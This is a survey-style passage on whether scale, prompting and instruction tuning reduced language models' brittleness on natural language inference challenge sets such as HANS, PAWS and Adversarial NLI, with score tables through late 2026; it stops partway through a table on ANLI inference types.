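# Whether larger and instruction-tuned language models became less brittle on language-understanding tests

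## Natural language inference, challenge sets and the failures of early models

Language models are programs that learn to predict words from very large amounts of text. Researchers compare them on standard tests, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers. Around 2018 to 2020, the best models came close to the human score on several tests of language understanding, and a few exceeded it. Yet the same models failed on simple variants of the questions, such as sentences with the subject and object swapped. The brittleness gap is the difference between a model's score on a standard test and its score on a variant that people find no harder. Models have since grown several hundredfold and developers train them differently, which raises the question of how much of the gap remains. Much of the early evidence for the gap comes from one task, natural language inference (NLI).

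### The task and its two large datasets

In an NLI question, the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave their annotators this example of a premise: "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" must be true if the premise is, so its label is entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true, but the premise doesn't give the dogs' age or purpose, so its label is neutral. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is labeled a contradiction, because the dogs cannot run and sit at the same time.

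That last label depends on a convention, since other pets could be on a couch somewhere else. Bowman and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic, which contradict each other only if both describe the same event. They therefore had the premise and hypothesis describe the same photograph.

*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) argues that NLI isolates meaning, because a model only has to choose one of three labels but must handle quantifiers, tense, belief and ambiguity to choose correctly. This helps explain why so much research settled on the task. Translation and dialogue also require a system to understand sentences, but a system can fail at them for other reasons, such as clumsy output.

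Bowman and colleagues released the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), which holds 570,152 sentence pairs. About 2,500 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, read photo captions without seeing the photos and wrote one hypothesis per label for each caption. Four other workers then labelled each of about a tenth of the pairs. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, and an individual label matched the majority 89% of the time.

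Captions describe visible scenes in short, simple sentences, so Williams and colleagues built a second corpus, Multi-Genre NLI (MNLI), with 433,000 pairs. Its premises come from ten kinds of English, including telephone calls, travel guides, fiction and the report of the 9/11 Commission. The training data and the "matched" test set cover five of these, and the "mismatched" test set covers the other five. ESIM, one of the best systems of the time, scored 86.7% on SNLI, 72.3% on matched MNLI and 72.1% on mismatched MNLI. The mismatched premises differ from the training data in topic and style, but the workers wrote every hypothesis to much the same instructions. *Lost in Inference* (2024) used both SNLI and MNLI to evaluate large language models.

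### Cues in the hypotheses

An in-distribution test set, which comes from the same source as the training data, shares whatever habits the writers had. Two groups checked for such habits by withholding the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses alone. It reached 67.0% accuracy on SNLI and 53.9% on matched MNLI, compared with 34.3% and 35.4% for always guessing the most common label. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a similar experiment with a neural network on ten datasets. It beat the most-common-label guess on six of them, with the largest margin on SNLI, where it reached 69.0%.

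Single words give away many of the answers. For each word *w* and label *l*, Poliak and colleagues computed the share of the word's occurrences that carry the label:

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

If a word had no connection with the label, about a third of its occurrences would fall under each of the three labels. In SNLI, "sleeping" occurs 108 times in their count, 88% of them in contradictions. "Nobody" occurs 52 times, always in a contradiction. "Sleeping" is probably so common in contradictions because a worker who needs a false sentence about a man inspecting a uniform can write that the man is asleep, and the same method works for almost any caption that describes an activity.

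Gururangan and colleagues found similar habits in how workers wrote hypotheses for the other labels. Workers wrote entailed sentences by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". They wrote neutral sentences by adding a cause or a purpose, which made them longer. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. The instructions may have encouraged these habits, since the example with the two dogs contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause about a stick, and all three patterns recur across the corpus.

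A shortcut is a surface cue that predicts the right answer in a dataset without the intended reasoning. A dataset can contain a shortcut even if a model that sees both sentences doesn't depend on it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split each test set into "easy" questions, which their classifier had answered correctly without seeing the premise, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. They ran three strong NLI systems on both parts. The best of them, DIIN, scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. On matched MNLI, it scored 87.6% on the easy part and 64.1% on the hard part.

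A drop of more than 20 points is what one would expect from systems that rely on the cues, but it is weaker evidence of a brittleness gap, because the hard questions may also be harder for people and the split does not control for that. The hard part also still contains cues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction that contains "no" makes the word a sign of the other two labels. In addition, some labels can be predicted from the hypothesis alone through ordinary knowledge. On a dataset that asks whether participants in an event were sentient, the network of Poliak and colleagues correctly classified experts as sentient and a campaign as not sentient without any premise.

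### How models learned the task

The systems in those experiments learned NLI mostly from the NLI datasets. From late 2018 the leading models started with pretraining, a long first stage of training on text without labels. To train *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) hid 15% of the words or word pieces in a passage and had the model restore them from the context on both sides. The training text was 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia. Other models, including OpenAI's GPT series, learn to predict the next word from the words before it. A model trained only to predict text is called a base model.

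Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on labelled examples of one task. For MNLI, Devlin and colleagues joined premise and hypothesis into a single input, added an output layer that scores each label, and adjusted all the model's weights on about 393,000 labelled pairs. The larger version of BERT reached 86.7% on the matched test set. When Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, fine-tuned the same model on only 500 pairs, accuracy fell to 61.8%. The majority vote of five human annotators, who had practised on 20 examples, was right 92.0% of the time.

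Scale means the number of a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), the amount of pretraining data and the amount of computation, which can grow separately. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, kept the design of the larger BERT, at 355 million parameters, and changed how it was trained. An improved training procedure, using roughly the same 16 gigabytes of text as BERT, raised accuracy on MNLI's development set from 86.6% to 89.0%. Ten times as much text and five times as many training steps added another 1.2 points. RoBERTa also scored 88.5 on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks that includes MNLI, above the 87.1 that Nangia and Bowman had estimated for humans.

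"Human level" in these years therefore meant matching paid workers who had practised for a few minutes. Nangia and Bowman called their estimate of human performance conservative. On one GLUE task, identifying duplicate questions from Quora, BERT beat the workers by more than 12 points, plausibly because it had learned the dataset's labelling quirks from 364,000 examples. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) later argued that the human baselines on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, are unreliable too.

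In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 made few-shot prompting prominent. In this method, a model receives a few solved examples in its input, followed by the question, and its weights stay unchanged. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fit in the input. Prompting with one example is called one-shot, and prompting with only an instruction is called zero-shot. They trained eight sizes of the model, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all on 300 billion words and word pieces, so any difference between them reflects size and the additional computation it requires. The largest has about 500 times as many parameters as the larger version of BERT.

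Instruction tuning trains a pretrained model on many tasks phrased as instructions, and developers often follow it with training on human preferences. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, rewrote more than 60 existing datasets as instructions and tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on them. They tested the tuned model, FLAN, on types of task excluded from the tuning. Without any solved examples, FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and on several NLI datasets it did much better than GPT-3 did with examples. The gain depended on the number of tuning datasets, the size of the model and the phrasing of the tasks as instructions. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) was also trained on human preferences. People ranked the model's answers, and further training made it more likely to give the kind they ranked highly.

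OpenAI released GPT-4, which had both kinds of training, in 2023 but did not publish its size, so comparisons by parameter count mostly stop there. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering, arrived with OpenAI's o1 in 2024.

### Tests built to expose shortcuts

A challenge set is a test set on which a known shortcut gives wrong answers. According to *NLI Data Sanity Check* (Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues, 2021), writers for Adversarial NLI (ANLI) received a premise and a label and composed a hypothesis that would lead BERT or RoBERTa to the wrong answer. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) used templates to generate questions in bulk for HANS, a set whose hypotheses reuse the premise's words. BERT failed on most of the HANS questions in which the hypothesis does not follow from the premise. For a contrast set,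 researchers make minimal edits to an existing test item, and most of these edits change the correct answer. In automatic perturbation, a program adds typos, substitutes synonyms or deletes text in the input to test how the answer changes. With models that take instructions, researchers can also reword or reformat the request while keeping its meaning, and any resulting change in the answers is called prompt sensitivity.

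### The question in 2020

By 2020 researchers widely accepted that fine-tuned models relied on shortcuts, but they disagreed about the cause. One possible cause was fine-tuning itself. Brown and colleagues argued that the risk of learning a false pattern grows with the model's capacity and the narrowness of its training data, so a large model fine-tuned on one dataset could be especially vulnerable. A model that works from a few examples in its prompt does not train on 393,000 crowd-written hypotheses, so it has far less opportunity to learn that "sleeping" signals a contradiction, though it could still pick up patterns that are common in its pretraining text.

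McCoy and colleagues attributed much of the failure to the training data rather than the models' design. BERT did well on other tests that require telling subject from object, so it seemed to have the grammatical information, but training on MNLI did too little to make it use that information. If so, a larger model fine-tuned on the same data might make the same mistakes.

Early results were mixed. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found that larger models and more pretraining text helped on HANS but made little difference on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but differ in meaning. They traced the gains to a few hundred training examples that contradicted the shortcut. Without such examples, most pretrained models did no better on HANS than models with no pretraining.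 In this account, larger models learn more from rare counterexamples but gain little on patterns they have not seen in training.

Those models had at most 355 million parameters, and all of them were fine-tuned. GPT-3 was the obvious model to test next, but it was still poor at NLI. On RTE, a small two-label NLI dataset, only the largest of its eight sizes clearly beat chance, and on ANLI the smaller ones were no better than guessing. A model that guesses on the ordinary questions can't show a meaningful drop in accuracy on the variants. Finding out whether the failures were specific to small fine-tuned models or would persist at larger scale therefore required models that could do NLI from a prompt.

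## How to tell whether the gap has closed

By 2022 OpenAI offered versions of GPT-3 that could do NLI from a prompt. *Prompting GPT-3 to Be Reliable* (Si, Gan and colleagues, 2022) compared one of them with fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on several tests built to expose shortcuts. GPT-3's accuracy fell far less between the standard tests and these than the fine-tuned models' did, but on HANS it answered fewer questions correctly than RoBERTa. Whether GPT-3 was less brittle therefore depends on whether we measure the drop in accuracy or the accuracy on the shortcut tests themselves.

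### GPT-3 against BERT and RoBERTa

Si and colleagues used code-davinci-002, the most accurate version of GPT-3 in their preliminary tests. For each test below, they drew 16 solved examples at random from the ordinary training data and put them in the prompt before the question. None of the examples came from a challenge set, so nothing in the prompt indicated that a shortcut would fail. BERT and RoBERTa learned the tasks by fine-tuning on the full training sets.

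The table gives accuracy in percent. QQP is the set of Quora question pairs in GLUE, and AdvGLUE consists of perturbed questions from five GLUE tasks. BoolQ is a set of yes/no questions about short passages.

| Standard test → variant | RoBERTa | RoBERTa's gap | GPT-3 | GPT-3's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI → HANS | 89.1 → 77.1 | 12.0 | 77.6 → 75.3 | 2.3 |
| QQP → PAWS | 89.0 → 39.5 | 49.5 | 83.5 → 73.7 | 9.8 |
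| GLUE → AdvGLUE | 91.7 → 51.7 | 40.0 | 84.2 → 69.3 | 14.9 |
| BoolQ → contrast set | 86.1 → 71.1 | 15.0 | 85.5 → 80.0 | 5.5 |

GPT-3 has the smaller gap in every row, but on HANS, RoBERTa has the higher absolute challenge accuracy (the score on the variant) by 1.8 points. RoBERTa would therefore have been slightly better for sentences like those in HANS, even though its gap is five times as large.

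On PAWS the two measures agree. RoBERTa does worse there than random guessing, and GPT-3 scores 34 points higher. The BoolQ row is the easiest to interpret because the two models score within a point of each other on the ordinary questions, so a difference there can't explain GPT-3's lead of almost nine points on the contrast set.

The AdvGLUE result depends more on which model GPT-3 is compared with. GPT-3 led RoBERTa by 17.6 points on the perturbed questions, but it led DeBERTa, a later model of the same kind as RoBERTa, by only 7.2. DeBERTa scored 62.1%. On the perturbed MNLI questions alone, DeBERTa and GPT-3 were almost level, at 55.5% and 56.4%. The gap between original and perturbed MNLI scores was much smaller for GPT-3, mainly because it had scored 13 points lower than DeBERTa on the originals.

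### Small gaps that say little

A weak model can have a small gap because it has little accuracy to lose. Si and colleagues also tested text-curie-001, a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, which scored 40.1% on QQP and 32.1% on PAWS. Its gap of 8.0 points is smaller than code-davinci-002's, although it got most of the questions wrong on both sets. Another version, text-davinci-001, has 175 billion parameters and scored 72.4% on QQP and 42.4% on PAWS, a gap of 30.0 points, so a very large model could still have a large gap.

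The gap between MNLI and HANS scores also depends on how many labels each test has. MNLI has three, while HANS has two, entailment and non-entailment. A model that guessed at random would score about 33% on MNLI and 50% on HANS, so it would seem to improve on the challenge set. GPT-3 scored well above chance on both, but subtracting one score from the other still ignores the difference in chance levels.

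An average score can also hide the failure that a challenge set is designed to find. In half of the HANS questions the hypothesis does follow from the premise, so the shortcut gives the right answer. GPT-3 averaged 86% on that half and 64% on the other half, where the shortcut fails. Accuracy also depended on how the hypothesis reused the premise's words. GPT-3 was right on 96.9% of the non-entailment questions when the hypothesis rearranged those words freely, but on only 42.2% when it repeated a complete phrase or clause from the premise. GPT-3 was right on 87.2% of the entailment questions of that second type, a 45-point difference that the overall gap of 2.3 points does not show.

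### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, faced a similar problem with models that label photographs. They give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% on a new set of photographs and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on both sets, yet its drop is almost three times as large. Because models with higher standard scores usually do better on new photographs as well, they proposed to measure how far a model exceeds what its standard score predicts:

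effective robustness = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is its accuracy on the changed test. β(acc₁) is the accuracy expected on the changed test from an ordinary model with the same accuracy on the standard test. To estimate β, Taori and colleagues converted each accuracy *p* to its log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and fitted a straight line to the results of 78 ordinary models. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero.

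The HANS figures illustrate the calculation. BERT scored 86.2% on MNLI and 71.4% on HANS. A line through the BERT and RoBERTa results predicts that GPT-3, which scored 77.6% on MNLI, would score about 56% on HANS. It scored 75.3%, about 19 points higher. Two models are far too few to fit a reliable line, so the exact number means little, but the example shows how GPT-3 can trail RoBERTa on HANS and still do much better than its MNLI score would predict.

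A model can have high effective robustness and still be too inaccurate to be useful. Taori and colleagues found that image models trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to pixels had, on average, 6.7 points of effective robustness on a test with neighbouring video frames. On the same test, this training made one common type of model 8.5 points less accurate on average. They call this change in accuracy relative robustness and recommend reporting it alongside effective robustness.

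Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, applied effective robustness to language. They tested more than 350 models, using SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, as the standard test and 15 other question-answering datasets as the changed ones. Prompted models scored much higher on the other datasets than the trend for fine-tuned models would predict from their SQuAD scores. However, the best prompted model and the best fine-tuned one did about equally well on those datasets. The prompted model counts as more robust because it scored more than ten points lower on SQuAD.

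Awadalla and colleagues found no strong link between size and effective robustness among fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models, which had at most 1.5 billion parameters. In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found that larger BERT models gained effective robustness in judging the sentiment of reviews, but hardly any in NLI or question answering. They also found that prompting without examples had no advantage over fine-tuning on a few examples phrased as prompts.

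The measure can also favour prompted models unfairly. A model trained on data like the standard test tends to score higher on that test than its general ability would suggest, which raises its predicted score on the changed test, making the model look less robust. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared image models trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, with others trained on a collection of captioned photographs. The caption-trained models looked more robust when ImageNet was the standard test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the standard test was drawn from the captioned photographs. Some of GPT-3's apparent advantage on HANS may likewise only reflect RoBERTa's training on MNLI.

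### The choice of baselines

Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, objected that Si and colleagues had chosen small baselines. GPT-3 has 500 times as many parameters as RoBERTa, and it was given only a few examples, while RoBERTa was given a full training set. In their view, the result holds for those models but doesn't show that prompting is more robust than fine-tuning.

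To compare prompting and fine-tuning fairly, Mosbach and colleagues tried both, with 16 examples each, on seven OPT models, which are openly available and similar in design to GPT-3. The seven ranged from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. The test was the set of HANS questions that rearrange the premise's words freely. At 13 billion parameters, fine-tuning beat prompting by 11 points when the examples came from RTE and by 8 points when they came from MNLI. At 30 billion, the two methods were about equal.

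The objection does less to weaken the claim that larger models are less brittle, because that claim is about size. Larger fine-tuned OPT models also did better on HANS. But the objection does undermine any attempt to credit prompting for GPT-3's results. Si and colleagues leave the cause open, listing prompting, the training data, the training objective and the model's design as possibilities.

Fine-tuning on far more than 16 examples gives a different result. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, tested two commercial models before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 SNLI pairs. Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 82.4% to 92.6% on SNLI, but its average on six harder NLI test sets fell from 76.9% to 65.9%. GPT-4o-mini rose from 85.0% to 92.5% on SNLI and fell from 64.8% to 59.6% on the harder sets. For both models, the gap widened and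 the score on the harder sets fell. Model size cannot explain these changes, because each model is compared with itself. The result supports Brown and colleagues' suspicion that fine-tuning on one narrow dataset is a source of brittleness. Mosbach and colleagues used at most 128 examples, which may be too few for the effect to appear.

### Three readings of the evidence

Some researchers conclude that scale has largely solved the problem. The PAWS result is good evidence for this, and Stacey and colleagues offer more. After fine-tuning, Gemini and RoBERTa both scored 92.6% on SNLI, but Gemini averaged 65.9% on the six harder sets and RoBERTa 42.6%, even though RoBERTa had trained on all of SNLI. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports a similar effect of size among InstructGPT models. When the examples in the prompt came from one set of film reviews and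 the test questions from another, small models lost up to 36%, while the largest stayed at around 90% accuracy. The change between sets was mild, however, because both draw on the same review website.

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, warns that researchers often cite the failures of outdated models as if they applied to current ones. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that adding distracting sentences to SQuAD passages cut one leading system's score from 81 to 39. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 89 on the original passages and 69 on the altered ones, yet later papers used the 2017 result to describe deep learning in general. Bowman also sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed pretrained models. Five studied only BERT, and none studied a model released after the summer of 2019.

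Bowman argues that researchers lose credibility when they understate what models can do, though he accepts that hype is also a problem. A company that sees its system working well has little reason to believe critics who call the system incapable, even when they are right that it causes harm. He asks authors who report a failure to state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. He doesn't ask the same for successes, because developers try to preserve those in the next model and remove the failures.

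Others conclude that scale reduced the failures without removing them. GPT-3's 42.2% on one type of HANS question and its 15-point loss on AdvGLUE fit this view. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) found in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* that the gains from size levelled off among models of up to 13 billion parameters and that basic errors remained. Bowman's warning now applies to these results too. They are sound evidence about the models of 2022 and 2023, but they are only a reason to test later models, not evidence of how those models perform.

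A more sceptical view is that many of the tests cannot show whether the gap has closed. Bowman makes this argument about test sets whose writers kept only questions that a particular model got wrong. Any model that makes mistakes would score zero on a set built from them, and similar models would also do badly, whatever their general ability. Even careful people would score zero on a set of questions where they disagreed with the majority label. Three of the six harder sets used by Stacey and colleagues are rounds of ANLI, a test built from model mistakes. Without them, Gemini's lead over RoBERTa shrinks from 23 points to 14.

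## Scores on Adversarial NLI from GPT-3 to the models of 2026

Most large models still make more mistakes on ANLI than on any other NLI test, and researchers have run it on models from BERT to those of late 2026. ANLI was built from examples that models got wrong, so its scores also show how much such a test disadvantages those particular models.

### How people built ANLI

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) tried to build a test that would stay difficult for longer than GLUE had. A Mechanical Turk worker saw a premise of a few sentences and a target label, then wrote a hypothesis to fit the label. A model already trained on NLI immediately classified it. If the model chose the target label, the worker could see how much probability it had given each label and try again, up to five times in round 1 and ten times in later rounds. If the model chose a different label,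 the worker wrote down why it might have gone wrong.

Two other people then labelled the pair. Nie and colleagues accepted it if both agreed with the writer, and asked a third person to break the tie if only one did. The development and test sets contain only these confirmed mistakes, while the training set also includes pairs that the model classified correctly. After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on the old and new data, and that model became the workers' next target.

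One passage in round 3 is a news report about a motorcyclist who hit a lamppost. The worker needed a hypothesis that the passage entailed and wrote "The Lamppost was stationary." The model labeled it neutral. The worker's explanation was "Lampposts don't typically move."

The table gives the target model and the size of each round. The last column shows the share of all the workers' hypotheses that the model got wrong and the verifiers confirmed. FEVER is a set of claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia.

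| Round | Target model | Target's NLI training data | Source of the passages | Training / development / test | Confirmed mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT-large | SNLI, MNLI | Wikipedia | 16,946 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 18.3% |
| 2 | RoBERTa-large, several copies | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | Wikipedia | 45,460 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 8.1% |
| 3 | RoBERTa-large, several copies | The same plus round 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to guides | 100,459 / 1,200 / 1,200 | 8.6% |

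Retraining made the models harder to fool. Workers needed an average of 3.4 attempts per passage in round 1 and 6.4 in rounds 2 and 3. The share of confirmed mistakes rose slightly in round 3, but only because that round added new kinds of passage. On Wikipedia passages, the share fell again, to 6.9%.

### The handicap for BERT and RoBERTa

BERT, trained on SNLI and MNLI, scored 0.0% on the round 1 test set because that set contains only examples it had got wrong. The RoBERTa models targeted in the next two rounds scored 19.3% on round 2 and 20.4% on round 3, well below the 33% expected from guessing. They scored above zero because each attempt to fool the model went to a randomly chosen copy, and the copies did not all make the same mistakes.

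The handicap is large enough to reverse the ranking of RoBERTa and BERT. After both had trained on round 1, RoBERTa scored 68.7% on that round and BERT scored 44.2%. But on round 2, which workers had written to fool RoBERTa, BERT scored 32.6% and RoBERTa 19.3%. The same happened in round 3, where BERT scored 33.4% and RoBERTa 20.4% after both had trained on the first two rounds.

After training on all three rounds, RoBERTa improved to 73.8% on round 1, 48.9% on round 2 and 44.4% on round 3. With the same training, XLNet, which had never been a target, scored six points lower than RoBERTa on round 1 but higher on rounds 2 and 3. A version of RoBERTa given only the hypotheses reached 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, within three points of the version given the premises as well. ANLI's hypotheses therefore contain some cues too, and these may account for most of RoBERTa's score above chance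 on those two rounds.

DeBERTa gives a fairer idea than RoBERTa of what a fine-tuned model can do on ANLI. In *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned DeBERTa-large on ANLI and MNLI and measured 77.8% on round 1, 66.2% on round 2 and 60.4% on round 3. These scores are 4, 17 and 16 points above RoBERTa's. DeBERTa is a stronger model in general, which would explain some improvement on every round, but is less likely to explain a gain four times as large on the two rounds that workers wrote to fool RoBERTa.

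Whether prompted models appear less brittle than fine-tuned ones depends on which fine-tuned model they are compared with. A prompted model that scores 60% on round 3 of Adversarial NLI is 16 points ahead of RoBERTa but level with DeBERTa.

### From GPT-3 to the base models of 2024

The Adversarial NLI questions weren't written to fool GPT-3, so that handicap can't explain its low scores in 2020. Its smaller versions did no better than guessing, even with solved examples in the prompt. On round 3, the largest version closed almost half the gap between chance and the best fine-tuned system, which scored about 48%, so GPT-3 scored roughly 40%. *Towards Better Few-Shot and Finetuning Performance with Forgetful Causal Language Models* (2022) reports round 3 scores that were also close to chance for the 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of PaLM, a Google model from 2022.

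By 2024 the larger base models scored well above chance. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan and colleagues tested three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, the largest with 405 billion parameters, and three Mistral models on the development set of ANLI's round 3. Larger models did better in both families. They far outperformed a fine-tuned BERT, but none exceeded 70%, and ANLI was the hardest of the five NLI datasets in the study. The models did poorly without solved examples, improved a great deal with one, and gained little from more than three or four.

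Madaan and colleagues also trained a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch and tested it during training. Its ANLI score began to improve after about 250 billion words and word pieces of training text, and passed the fine-tuned BERT's after about 500 billion. GPT-3's entire training run used 300 billion. GPT-3's weakness may therefore be partly due to too little training text, along with any limits of its size and design.

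### Scores by round

Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, tested several models with eight solved examples in the prompt. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, report scores by round for OLMo 3, an openly documented base model, with five examples. The table lists these scores alongside those of the fine-tuned models. All figures are percentages, and the last column is the simple average of the three rounds.

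| Model | Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Fine-tuned | 57.6 | 48.0 | 43.2 | 49.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | Fine-tuned | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 55.7 |
| DeBERTa-large | Fine-tuned | 77.8 | 66.2 | 60.4 | 68.1 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | Eight examples | 70.3 | 60.3 | 61.3 | 63.9 |
| GPT-4o | Eight examples | 70.7 | 61.1 | 61.6 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Eight examples | 74.0 | 64.5 | 64.1 | 67.5 |
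| OLMo 3 32B | Five examples | 75.0 | 64.4 | 60.8 | 66.7 |

Between round 1 and round 3, RoBERTa's score falls by 29 points, DeBERTa's by 17, and the prompted models' by 9 to 14. The later rounds seem harder for every model, but much of RoBERTa's drop is specific to RoBERTa.

The prompted models of 2024 and 2025 had not overtaken the best fine-tuned model, DeBERTa. It has a tiny fraction of the parameters of a model like Llama 3.1 405B, yet it scores seven points higher than GPT-4o on round 1 and five points higher on round 2. GPT-4o scores one point higher on round 3. However, DeBERTa was trained on more than 160,000 ANLI pairs, while GPT-4o was given eight.

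### The models of late 2026

In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight large models without giving them any solved examples. The table shows the models' accuracy on the original MNLI questions and their average accuracy over the three rounds of ANLI.

| Model | MNLI | ANLI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 71.8 | 77.9 | −6.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 75.2 | 13.7 |
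| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 71.4 | 10.1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 63.6 | 17.1 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 61.6 | 27.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 57.7 | 16.5 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 55.6 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 51.4 | 37.4 |

Qwen and Grok score well above DeBERTa's 68.1%, Qwen with no examples in the prompt. Grok's lead over Qwen could be due to chance, since Grok answered only 400 questions per task. The eight models include no recent one from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google (GPT-4o dates from 2024), so the best score possible in late 2026 may well be higher.

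Size explains some of the differences but not most of them. The two OLMo models were trained on the same data, and the larger one scores ten points higher on ANLI but almost the same on MNLI. Yet Qwen, with 27 billion parameters, beats the 32-billion-parameter OLMo by almost 14 points and Muse Glimmer, at 30 billion, by almost 20. The OLMo models are base models, which probably puts them at a disadvantage when the prompt contains only an instruction.

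Some of the lower scores also reflect a preference for one label. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 52% of the MNLI questions, where a third would be expected. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis correct for this preference in some of their results by subtracting each label's average score before picking the highest, which raises OLMo 3 32B's ANLI average from 61.6% to 64.0%. The OLMo figures in the table by round include this correction, so they are not strictly comparable with the other rows.

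The last column is close to a brittleness gap, though Muse Glimmer's is smaller than Qwen's only because its MNLI score is so low. Grok is unusual because it scores higher on the set designed to be difficult than on MNLI. One possible reason is that many MNLI labels depend on conventions or readers' assumptions, and a model that reasons carefully may reject them. Consistent with this explanation, Grok correctly answered 98.2% of new questions written in MNLI's style, after volunteers had confirmed the labels and the researchers had dropped disputed items. Dropping those items also made the questions easier, so the comparison is only suggestive.

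### Why GPT-4o has two different scores

GPT-4o averages 64.4% in one of these studies and 71.4% in the other. The random choice of questions is unlikely to explain the difference. Honda and Oka sampled up to 500 questions per round and repeated the test with four random draws, and the scores for each round varied by only two or three points.

Honda and Oka's prompts contained eight examples from the training data of ANLI's first round, while Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave only an instruction and asked for a one-word answer. Examples normally help, as they did for Llama and OLMo, so it is surprising that GPT-4o did better without them. The wording of the instruction and the version of the model may matter. Honda and Oka used the August 2024 release, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis do not specify theirs. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so the cause remains unknown.

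The seven-point difference is larger than both the gap between GPT-4o and DeBERTa and the roughly four points that GPT-4o gained when Honda and Oka asked it to reason step by step. Small differences between models tested in separate ANLI studies therefore mean very little.

### Have the models seen the questions?

ANLI has been public since 2019, so its questions could be in the training data of later models, and its passages certainly are. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the training text of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, for runs of 13 words or word pieces from each question. They found 72% of the passages from round 1, 71% from round 2 and 34% from round 3, but at most 4% of the longer hypotheses in any round. This suggests that the training text contained the Wikipedia articles but not the test.

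Familiar passages do not seem to help much. If they did, round 2 should be noticeably easier than round 3, but GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Phi-4 each score within a point on the two. Madaan and colleagues tested two models they had trained themselves by removing questions that overlapped with the training text and checking whether scores fell. They found no convincing sign of inflated scores on any of the datasets. The check is weak for ANLI because almost every question shares at least one run of eight words or word pieces with the training text, which leaves very few questions without overlap to compare.

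### What the remaining errors mean

Answering an ANLI question often takes more than comparing two sentences. A linguist spent several hundred hours annotating all 3,200 development questions for *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020), marking which of 40 kinds of inference each one required. The table gives the share of questions in each broad group of inferences, and a question could belong to several.

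| Kind of inference | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, dates and ages | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
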